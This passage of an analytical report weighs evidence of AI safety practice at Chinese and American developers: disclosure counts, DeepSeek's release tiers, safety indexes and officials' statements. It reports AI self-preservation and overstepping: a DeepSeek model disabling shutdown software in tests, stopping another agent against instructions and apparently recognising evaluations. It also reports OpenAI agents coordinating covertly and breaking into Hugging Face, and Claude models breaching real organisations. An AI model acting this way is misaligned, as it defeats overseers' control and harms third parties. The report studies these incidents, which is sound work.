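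| A delayed or withheld release | Claim a safety motive for a delay that had another cause | A finished model, spare chips and rivals who are gaining customers |

Test results are better evidence of safety practice than staffing because outsiders can sometimes check them. If a model's weights are open, anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests, but nobody outside the company can audit a safety team's budget. Many Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so foreigners can examine Chinese models more thoroughly than Chinese researchers can examine American ones.

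The signals are ranked by how hard they are to fake, but one that is hard to fake may still leave the forecaster's question unanswered. An independent test shows how one model behaves, but not whether its developer would delay the next model if it tested badly. A delay is direct evidence of that willingness, but delays are rare, so in most years a forecaster has to rely on weaker evidence.

### SemiAnalysis's count of published test results

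In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found published results for 31 of the models (3.6%). Nine of the 857 (1.1%) had results available at or before launch.

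The researchers counted a result only if it was specific and belonged to a named model. It could concern harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general claims that a company had trained or evaluated a model for safety. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases, which leaves 13 where they apparently found something that did not meet their definition.

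The 3.6% figure depends heavily on what counts as a release. The total includes 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, as the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) explained. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship and also released it in eight smaller sizes would have one result for nine releases. The researchers warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

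SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but a count that included every minor American model since 2021 might also produce a low percentage. Baptista makes clear in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, the French version of the Reuters story, that SemiAnalysis assessed disclosure, not whether companies had tested internally.

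SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more useful for judging attitudes to catastrophic risk, and minor releases cannot distort it because it concerns only the most capable models. However, it still covers only what companies published, so a forecaster has to decide how much to infer from the absence of published tests.

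### What silence reveals about testing

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer tests for dangerous capabilities, then searches and finds nothing published. A developer that does not test has no results to publish, so the forecaster needs to know how often developers that do test keep quiet. If p is the starting probability and s is the share of testing developers that publish nothing, then

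P(tests, given silence) = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p)

If 80% of developers that test publish nothing, the calculation is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), and the estimate falls from 50% to 44%. If only 10% of them publish nothing, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), and the estimate falls to 9%. The next table adds two other starting estimates.

| Starting estimate that the developer tests | After silence, if 80% of testing developers publish nothing | After silence, if 10% do |
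|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 80% | 76% | 29% |

A developer's silence about safety testing can therefore be much stronger evidence in one country than in another. People used to American disclosure customs may apply them to Chinese companies without noticing. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing before release, because its documentation mentioned none. It acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model and kept the results private. It also warned that the lack of transparency strengthened the case for American companies to race and for Washington to restrict chips, so a wrong guess about s could affect American policy.

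SemiAnalysis's figure rules out some combinations of testing and disclosure rates, but it cannot determine s. If nobody invented results, the share of releases with a published result equals the share that developers tested multiplied by the share of tested releases whose results they published. If the nine companies tested half of the 857 models, they published nothing about 93% of the models they tested. If they published nothing about only 10% of the models they tested, they tested about 4% of their releases. The count is equally consistent with both cases, so a forecaster needs other evidence about Chinese disclosure customs.

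Some of that evidence suggests that Chinese companies and institutes do run tests whose results outsiders cannot use. In July 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, released evaluations of two DeepSeek models, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four GLM models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It rated nine of the 15 as medium risk. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported, so readers cannot match them to particular models. According to Arab48, DeepSeek's general document on its models and training also mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks but gives no results for a named version.

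These examples support a high s for ordinary safety testing in China. They are weaker evidence about dangerous-capability tests, which Chinese rules do not yet require. A forecaster could reasonably use two values of s, treating silence about content safety tests as nearly meaningless and silence about biological or loss-of-control tests as a moderate reason to doubt they were run.

Another easy mistake is to count the same silence repeatedly. Suppose s is 80% and a company releases ten models without any results. A forecaster who treated each release as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 0.8 ten times and cut a 50% estimate to about 10%. But if the company has a habit of publishing nothing, the silent releases after the first add almost no information, and the estimate should stay near 44%. A departure from habit is more informative. If Anthropic released a flagship model without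 a safety report, or ByteDance published a full set of biological tests, observers would have good reason to revise their view of the company.

### ByteDance's team and DeepSeek's conditions

Two leading Chinese developers made public commitments soon after SemiAnalysis's count ended. In mid-October 2026 ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for it worldwide. Seed called this a long-term investment in AI safety, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

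ByteDance Seed's new AGI safety team will write rules for model behaviour, build safety evaluations and look for ways to improve safety training at each stage of a model's development. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) reports that the team will also work on ways to monitor, block and trace unknown risks. Its remit includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, so it extends well beyond the content rules that Chinese regulators enforce.

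Its place in the company is informative too. Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that Chinese developers had mostly put safety work under general corporate compliance, and that Seed was reportedly the first frontier lab in China to give it a separate department. The team's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui. That puts safety staff closer to decisions about training, but it also means they answer to the person responsible for producing better models.

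The new department is partly a reorganisation, since Seed moved its Responsible AI team and some of its chat-model staff into it. The News' *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* reports that Seed has promised the department computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. Seed also plans to have outside institutions validate the department's work. If Seed keeps the promise about computing, it will have substantially fewer chips for building models, but outsiders have no figures yet on how much computing the department receives. Seed says that safety determines whether companies can deploy models at scale, which gives it a commercial reason to fund the team, though not necessarily to postpone a model that customers already want.

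DeepSeek's policy goes further because it describes when the company would withhold something valuable, the weights of its future models. The company set the conditions for publishing them in early December 2026. It will assess each model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table combines details from TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026).

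| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Further analysis and safeguards, then approval from an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the company's red lines |

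A model that reaches L3 in any one area falls under the strictest condition. If DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. Testers must also examine candidates for open release with the filters that protect DeepSeek's own website turned off. This is sensible, since anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

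The policy has several weaknesses as evidence of restraint. DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), and documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders cannot check the decision. The tiers also depend on what competitors have released. If another company publishes the weights of a more dangerous model, a DeepSeek model in L2 could drop to L1 without becoming any safer. And the policy governs the release of weights, so DeepSeek could train an L3 model at full speed and sell access to it online.

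DeepSeek might also withhold a model's weights to make money. It would lose some of the popularity its open models have brought, but customers who could no longer download its best model might pay to use it through the company's cloud service. The licensing rules for AI exports that Beijing proposed in October could be a third motive. If DeepSeek also kept the model off its paid service, safety would be a much more likely explanation.

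This distinction affects the forecast question about whether a leading Chinese developer will announce a safety delay of at least a month by 30 June 2027. DeepSeek's policy makes such an announcement more likely because it includes delay as an option. But the forecaster should decide now whether withholding the weights of a model already on sale online would count as a delay. Withholding them would be a real precaution, though it would not show that DeepSeek was willing to slow its research.

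Other Chinese developers have already accepted small sacrifices. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, and Wagner and Lindblad (2026) noted in October that Moonshot had curbed such abilities in its Kimi model. Outsiders can partly check these claims by testing whether a model is worse at attacking computer systems than its general programming skill would predict.

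### Independent tests of the models

Most outside testing of Chinese models depends on universities, companies and non-profit groups. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that China's safety institute, CnAISDA, did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing, runs a public monitor that compares capability and safety scores for 47 frontier models. The monitor covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia staff also contributed to a risk report on more than 20 models, which is listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. American models have a higher average safety score than Chinese ones on the monitor, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* attributes most of the difference to OpenAI and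 Anthropic.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research group, found a similar order when he studied resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to break, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and Chinese models were easier still. Two groups in different countries reached similar results, so national bias probably doesn't explain them. A forecaster in Beijing can conclude that "American AI safety" largely describes two companies, whose habits are poor evidence about xAI or Meta.

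Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, mostly to see whether an agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several scenarios, including those involving blackmail and dangerous tools. But when warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

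In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun took no money, free computing or private access from DeepSeek, which makes its findings more credible. But this also meant the researchers could use only the public service and could not see what tests DeepSeek had run before release. They cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use.

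Fangcun's results suggest that DeepSeek's safety controls improved while the company was publishing little about them. Some of that improvement could be a side effect of better training for following instructions rather than deliberate safety work, and the tests cannot show how much. Even so, the results are better evidence about the model than the absence of a published test result.

### Applying the same standard to American developers

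American developers look better than Chinese ones when judged by their documents. A Chinese analyst who relied on those documents alone would have made two opposite mistakes in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published long safety documents and employed large safety teams, but both failed to contain some of their own tests, and the documents gave little warning of these incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured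 evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

The public knows about these incidents partly because the companies disclosed them and let outsiders investigate. If Chinese developers rarely disclose such failures, the small number of Chinese incident reports is weak evidence that these developers' tests are better contained. Reuters has reported that Chinese AI agents also deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests.

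Written pledges were also a poor guide to later restraint. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. A foreign observer could reasonably have predicted from these changes that none of the four companies would slow down unless its rivals did.

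Yet Anthropic and OpenAI each paused some training in August without a rival first agreeing to stop. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Further pauses followed in the autumn.

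These pauses rank near the top of the evidence table because training time is expensive and competitors kept working. But they came after public failures, when the companies also had reputations to repair and regulators to satisfy. They are good evidence that the two companies will stop for weeks after a serious incident, but weaker evidence that either would stop for a year over a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. A Chinese developer that had not had a similar public incident would have had less opportunity to show the same willingness.

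Withheld releases in the United States are also ambiguous because the government may have asked for them. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* complained that private companies were grading their own safety work and making the final decision on releases. But by summer, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, officials had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its new model so that they could evaluate it first. An observer in Beijing who credited OpenAI alone for that delay would overestimate the company's caution and underestimate Washington's influence.

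### What a safety index can compare

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of developers. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 and gave grades from A to F. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area, and the Institute averaged the results. The table shows overall scores out of 4.3, grades in two of the areas, and which companies answered the Institute's survey.

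| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
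| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The two middle columns help show how much disclosure affects the results. The grades for current harms draw on outcomes such as benchmark scores, privacy protection and responses to incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored close to OpenAI and above Meta on these. The grades for risk assessment depend on evidence of dangerous-capability tests, outside reviews and bug bounties, and both Chinese companies failed. They may do less of this work, publish less about it, or both. Only the part of the gap due to publishing less would be bias in the index.

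Several indicators favour companies that take part in Western institutions. One records whether a company reported to a process run by the G7, of which China is not a member, and another whether it signed the EU's code of practice. A third records whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. A company that does not answer loses credit on that indicator and the chance to supply private evidence for the others. The five companies that answered took the top five places, but the benefit of answering was not always large. Z.ai finished just 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, which did not respond.

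The Future of Life Institute tried to reduce these problems by explaining China's rules to reviewers in each area, and the panel included Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing. The reviewers may have been generous to the three Chinese companies in one respect, because they attributed much of those companies' scores to China's regulations rather than to the companies' own initiative. Language and nationality cannot explain the whole ranking. Mistral, based in the jurisdiction with the strictest AI law, came last, and the American company xAI ranked below two Chinese companies.

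The index also leaves out ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent, and its evidence predates DeepSeek's December policy. It could not independently verify company claims, and it acknowledges that its focus on documents might undervalue safety culture. The separate grades are more useful for forecasting restraint than the overall score, because the overall score combines watermarks and user privacy with tests for catastrophic risks.

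### How nuclear power and air traffic control measure safety culture

Other dangerous industries have tried for decades to measure what these documents miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The agency now advises plant operators to combine document reviews with questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and direct observation. Each method can expose a weakness in the others. For example, a plant's manual may require staff to stop whenever they are unsure, but interviewers may learn that managers punish those who do.

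Nuclear operators inspect one another through the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which they founded after Chernobyl. Experienced staff from other plants, often in other countries, visit a site, watch its work and report to its managers. The detailed reports normally stay confidential, which gives the host a reason to be candid but prevents the public from using them to compare countries.

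EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation for European air traffic control, has supported surveys of staff at national air traffic services. Employees say, for instance, whether colleagues report mistakes and whether managers act on safety concerns. Discussions with staff then help explain the answers, since a low score could mean that management is poor or that employees feel safe enough to criticise it.

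In *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, Noort, Reader, Shorrock and colleagues (2016) examined whether such surveys are comparable across borders, using answers from 13,616 air traffic management employees in 21 European countries. Safety culture scores tended to be lower in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance, the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's measure of how uncomfortable people in a country are with ambiguity.

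This result has at least two possible explanations. People who dislike uncertainty may be less willing to report a problem they aren't sure about or to question an instruction, which would make their workplaces less safe. Or they may rate the same workplace more harshly on a questionnaire than other people would. A survey alone cannot fully distinguish these explanations, so a gap between two countries' scores may partly reflect national habits that have little to do with how carefully people work.

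The same problem would affect a survey of AI developers. Suppose that 70% of engineers at an American company and 50% at a Chinese one said they could stop a dangerous training run. The American engineers might have more power to do so, or they might just be more willing to say they have it. A change within one company would be easier to interpret. If the Chinese figure rose to 65% after the company created a safety department, national differences in how people answer surveys would be unlikely to explain the rise, although staff might have learned which answer their managers wanted.

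The nuclear and aviation methods depend on access that AI developers rarely grant. Most air traffic services are national monopolies, so they lose little when foreign colleagues see how they work. A frontier developer that let a rival's engineers watch a training run could give away its most valuable methods. Confidential interviews by people who do not work for a competitor would carry less of that risk. Interviewers could ask staff in both countries about specific events, such as the last time someone delayed a run over a safety concern and what happened to that person. The answers would still depend on trust, but national differences in how people use rating scales would affect them less.

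## Finding out what leaders, researchers and publics believe

Laws and company conduct show how people have behaved so far. To predict how they would behave in a new situation, such as a long American slowdown, a forecaster also needs to know how soon they expect very powerful AI, how much they fear it, and what they think they would lose by waiting. The evidence for these beliefs is mostly speeches, essays, interviews and survey answers, all of which people can tailor to an audience.

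A good test case is the belief, common in Washington, that China's leaders are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. According to the Trivium China Podcast, when the Trump administration rejected Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026, it argued that the United States could not risk slowing down because China was not slowing down. If China's leaders are racing, they would probably treat an American pause as a chance to overtake. They might refuse to slow down even if they are not racing, though for reasons that a negotiator could more easily address.

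### Is China's leadership racing to build AGI?

Analysts disagree partly because they define racing differently. In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate on the question between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", and defined racing as having leaders who expect AGI within years rather than decades and invest accordingly. Other analysts count a government as racing if it funds any research towards AGI.

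Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the strongest case that China's government is pursuing AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) calls AGI a goal that the national government shares with Chinese companies and institutes. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a platform for general AI. A year later, a Peking University group opened a second institute in the same zone. Its chief scientist, Zhu Songchun, also founded the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence.

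The second Wuhan institute is building a "social simulator", a virtual society in which AI agents interact and learn from data about people and public services. China's main science funding body included this kind of simulation in its January 2025 guide for AGI research. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks". If he is right, China could reach AGI without the enormous data centres that American companies are building, and observers who looked only for such data centres would miss it.

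ChinaTalk's Believer also cites evidence from the top of the state. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, stressed the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years for the AI industry. The Believer argues that American export controls, by keeping chips out, are the reason nobody in China has built a cluster of 100,000 chips.

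The Skeptic replies that the Politburo's term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that an article in People's Daily, the party newspaper, later explained it as AI that can do many tasks. Chan (2026) repeats this argument in *Does China care about AGI?*, but the People's Daily passage he translates also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise in a human-like way. The translation argument therefore shows that Chinese officials can mean something modest by the term, but not that they always do.

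The Skeptic's evidence about money is more persuasive. Bank of China's promise comes to $28 billion a year, spread over chips, robotics, new materials and much else, while the American Stargate project aimed to spend $100 billion a year on computing for AI alone. When the industry ministry listed AGI as a funding priority, the projects it described called for data centres with just 1,024 chips. China added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters. Export controls cannot explain why it scattered them among small and often underused centres.

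Wuhan's computing capacity suggests the same thing. Hannas and colleagues report that the city's AI Computing Center reached 400 petaflops in September 2024. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about one petaflop in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so if the centre uses the same measure, it had the computing power of about 400 H100s. Zhu's approach may need less computing than large language models do, but 400 chips is a small investment for a government that expected AGI within a few years.

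Hannas and colleagues treat Zhu's Beijing institute as a sign of national ambition, while Chan cites it to show that Beijing talks about AGI openly and so has no obvious secret programme. Chan proposes three tests based on what Beijing does. The table compares what he saw in February 2026 with later evidence.

| What a government racing to AGI would do | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
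| Import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible | Allowed some imports while protecting domestic chipmakers | Regulators were still blocking purchases in May |
| Take over companies' data centres and pool their computing power | Was slowly linking scattered centres, with no takeovers | Central planners gained more say over where to build, mainly to prevent waste |
| Keep the best models closed | Promoted open models | Developers reported no pressure to close them in July, though officials were considering export limits |

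The later evidence comes from DigiChina's *Forum* on China's new five-year plan, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, and Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* None of it overturns Chan's conclusion, but two of his three tests are weaker than they look. A government planning a long race might refuse foreign chips in order to build an industry that sanctions couldn't stop. A country that is behind loses less by publishing its models because it has no lead to protect. Pooling computing power is the best test, because taking data centres from Alibaba and Tencent would damage businesses that Beijing values.

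On this evidence, a state-run sprint to AGI is unlikely. ChinaTalk reached the same conclusion about government policy, and Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, healthcare and other sectors. But most of this evidence dates from before spring 2026, when Anthropic revealed what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. Sheehan said in May that the Chinese government had already put loss of control on its agenda but had not settled on a view of it. Since the Mythos disclosure, he had heard from people who deal with different parts of the bureaucracy, and some described officials as relaxed while others described them as shaken.

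In July Xi Jinping spoke publicly of AI "loss of control". According to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, this was his first known use of the phrase about AI specifically. China's senior leaders had asked for "controllable" AI for years, but the Carnegie Endowment noted that the context suggested they meant national security and Chinese ownership of the technology. The new phrase is harder to read that way, though DigiChina's contributor doubted that Xi meant AI pursuing goals of its own. If China's leaders come to believe that AI could escape control, they will also believe that it could be extraordinarily powerful. That could lead them to restrain their developers, or to start the race that Washington thinks is already under way.

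### Officials and company founders

Several Chinese founders say plainly that they are aiming for AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said "Our destination is AGI", using the English acronym, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin named his company after its mission to reach AGI. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has predicted that AI will go on to surpass human intelligence and improve itself. But founders do not all agree either. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was still far from AGI.

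Founders also have reasons to exaggerate, because talk of AGI attracts engineers and investors. Wu's statements are more credible than most because in early 2025 his company committed 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) over three years to computing infrastructure, more than it had invested over the previous decade. But that is about $17.5 billion a year, much less than the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

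Chan also finds that Chinese technology leaders, unlike American ones, rarely predict that AGI is a year or two away or claim that whoever gets there first will win permanently. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has argued that once someone shows that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars. People who think like this have less reason to panic about being second, but also less reason to stop when the front-runner stops, since they do not think AGI is near.

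Officials seem to be thinking about a different contest. Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, describes it as a decade-long effort to supply the AI systems that developing countries rely on, write the global rules and get the most economic use out of the technology. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) similarly argues that the race metaphor obscures how the two countries' goals differ.

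Sheehan compares Beijing's handling of AI with how it handled the internet. With the internet, officials first got control of political content, then encouraged companies to spread the technology through the economy, and finally regulated its wider social effects. He thinks AI is just entering the last phase. If so, officials may become more willing to burden developers with rules, starting with rules on harms such as addiction and job losses.

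The gap between founders and officials matters because founders decide how fast to train with the chips they have, while officials influence how many chips they get. Chinese labs want to buy more chips from Nvidia, but Gewirtz notes that regulators have stopped them.

### Two American readings of the same government

Two documents from the summer of 2026 show how differently informed readers can view China. In June, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), described Chinese AI as a serious threat to American security. In July, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Promising Signals* to demonstrate China's desire to coordinate on AI risk.

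MIRI relies almost entirely on statements. It quotes Xi's speech, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino" (an obvious danger that everyone ignores), China's ambassador to the United Nations comparing AI to a runaway horse, and scientists who fear human extinction. It cites no Chinese law that restricts training, no examples of enforcement and no company's test results.

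Remler concludes that China governs AI for political control rather than safety in the Western sense, based on the country's laws, its institutions and the behaviour of its models. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to help the intelligence services. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI to reflect "socialist core values" and give the authorities access to training data. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models.

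When MIRI and Remler use the same documents, they select different parts. MIRI quotes the passage in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative that supports an international institution for AI, while Remler sees the initiative as a defence of state sovereignty. Remler picks out "challenges to existing social order" from the safety risks in TC260's 2025 safety framework, which also contains a warning that AI might escape human control.

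Most of their claims are compatible. Xi can fear losing control of AI and also use it to censor critics. But they disagree about whether a party that uses AI to stay in power would accept limits on its own developers. Remler thinks Americans who advocate cooperation with Beijing are "willfully ignorant" of how it uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. MIRI takes the statements as evidence of a willing partner.

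Remler's description of the party is consistent with both MIRI's view and his own. He says it tolerates no independent centres of power, which gives it an unusually strong reason to fear a machine that nobody can command. But it may also be unusually confident that it can control whatever its companies build, and Remler reads its eagerness to spread AI as a sign of that confidence. If Beijing ordered a delay to a powerful model that threatened neither censorship nor party authority, that would be good evidence for MIRI's view. Remler's view would gain support if Beijing exempted military and police systems from every safety rule it wrote.

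### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't committed to anything by it. Most of MIRI's evidence is cheap talk. A little algebra shows when an act is a costly signal instead.

Suppose a government could hold back a powerful model at a cost of k in lost income and prestige. It would gain b from being believed, for example through concessions from a rival. If it thinks the model is dangerous, it also avoids an expected harm of h. A worried government will hold the model back if b + h is greater than k, and an unworried one will do so only if b is greater than k. The act therefore separates the two when

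b < k < b + h

If k is less than b, even an unworried government would hold the model back to get the concessions. Offering a rival large rewards for restraint can therefore make its restraint weaker evidence that it is worried.

A forecaster can then update an estimate with Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if worried) / P(evidence if not worried)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% estimate that a government is worried about losing control of AI. The forecaster thinks a worried government has a 90% chance of giving a speech about loss of control, and an unworried one has a 60% chance because the speech makes it look responsible. The speech multiplies the odds that the government is worried by 1.5 and raises the estimate to 60%. If a worried government has a 20% chance of ordering a costly delay to a model and an unworried one has a 2% chance, an order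 multiplies the odds by ten and raises the estimate from 50% to 91%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a dozen speeches may be weaker evidence than one delayed model, especially since a government that gives one speech is likely to give the others too.

Statements that don't bind the speaker can still be informative when the speaker would gain little by misleading the audience, so what Chinese experts tell one another is better evidence of their beliefs than what they tell foreigners. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines three prominent scientists mainly through Chinese-language sources, many of them speeches to entirely Chinese audiences. Remarks that nobody translated are unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners. Party guidelines limit what such scientists say but leave them considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership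 has not yet settled its view.

The same three scientists show why it helps to compare what people say with what they do. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and has asked for as much investment in managing risks as in development, but his academy has produced little safety research. Zhou Bowen says that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, and his Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of China's best work on dangerous-capability tests. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University has warned about uncontrollable AI for years, but he is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards. Zhou's statements deserve the most weight because he has committed staff and computing power to acting on them.

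Some experts also have direct access to the leadership. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that self-improving AI could lead to loss of control. Politburo members probably had the chance to hear this argument from someone they had chosen to consult, though that does not show they agreed with it.

China's government has sent at least one costly signal. In 2023, as ChatGPT spread around the world, companies put off launching chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI. The delay shows that Beijing will hold back AI products when it thinks governance has fallen behind. But the rules dealt largely with content, so the episode fits Remler's account at least as well as MIRI's. DeepSeek's policy on withholding model weights could become a clearer signal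 about catastrophic risk if the company ever applies it at a loss.

### Beijing's answer to the calls to slow down

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX soon endorsed it. On Sunday a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). China Daily wrote on Monday that the American companies wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The same day, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of fearmongering.

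These reactions could come from a government that does not care about the risk, or from one that cares but distrusts Amodei. His essay gave Beijing plenty of reason for distrust. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, as quoted in The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). In The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile*, Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out the contradiction in Amodei saying that pacing AI would eventually need China's cooperation while asking for restrictions to widen the American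 lead.

Almost any Chinese government would have rejected that package. A hostile reply was close to 100% likely whether or not Beijing was worried about AI risk, so by Bayes' rule the reply should hardly change a forecaster's estimate of how worried Beijing is.

The details are slightly more informative. Global Times argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI, which implies that the risk exists. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* noted that China Daily's editorial ended by calling for cooperation on dangers that neither country could manage alone. Both texts are in English and commit China to nothing, but Chinese officials had also been raising the subject without prompting from Amodei. On 1 September Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration called for vigilance about frontier models that escape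 their test environments and attack real systems. On 14 September, the day the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, TC260 published the version of its safety framework that warns of self-improving AI, the danger that Amodei had put first.

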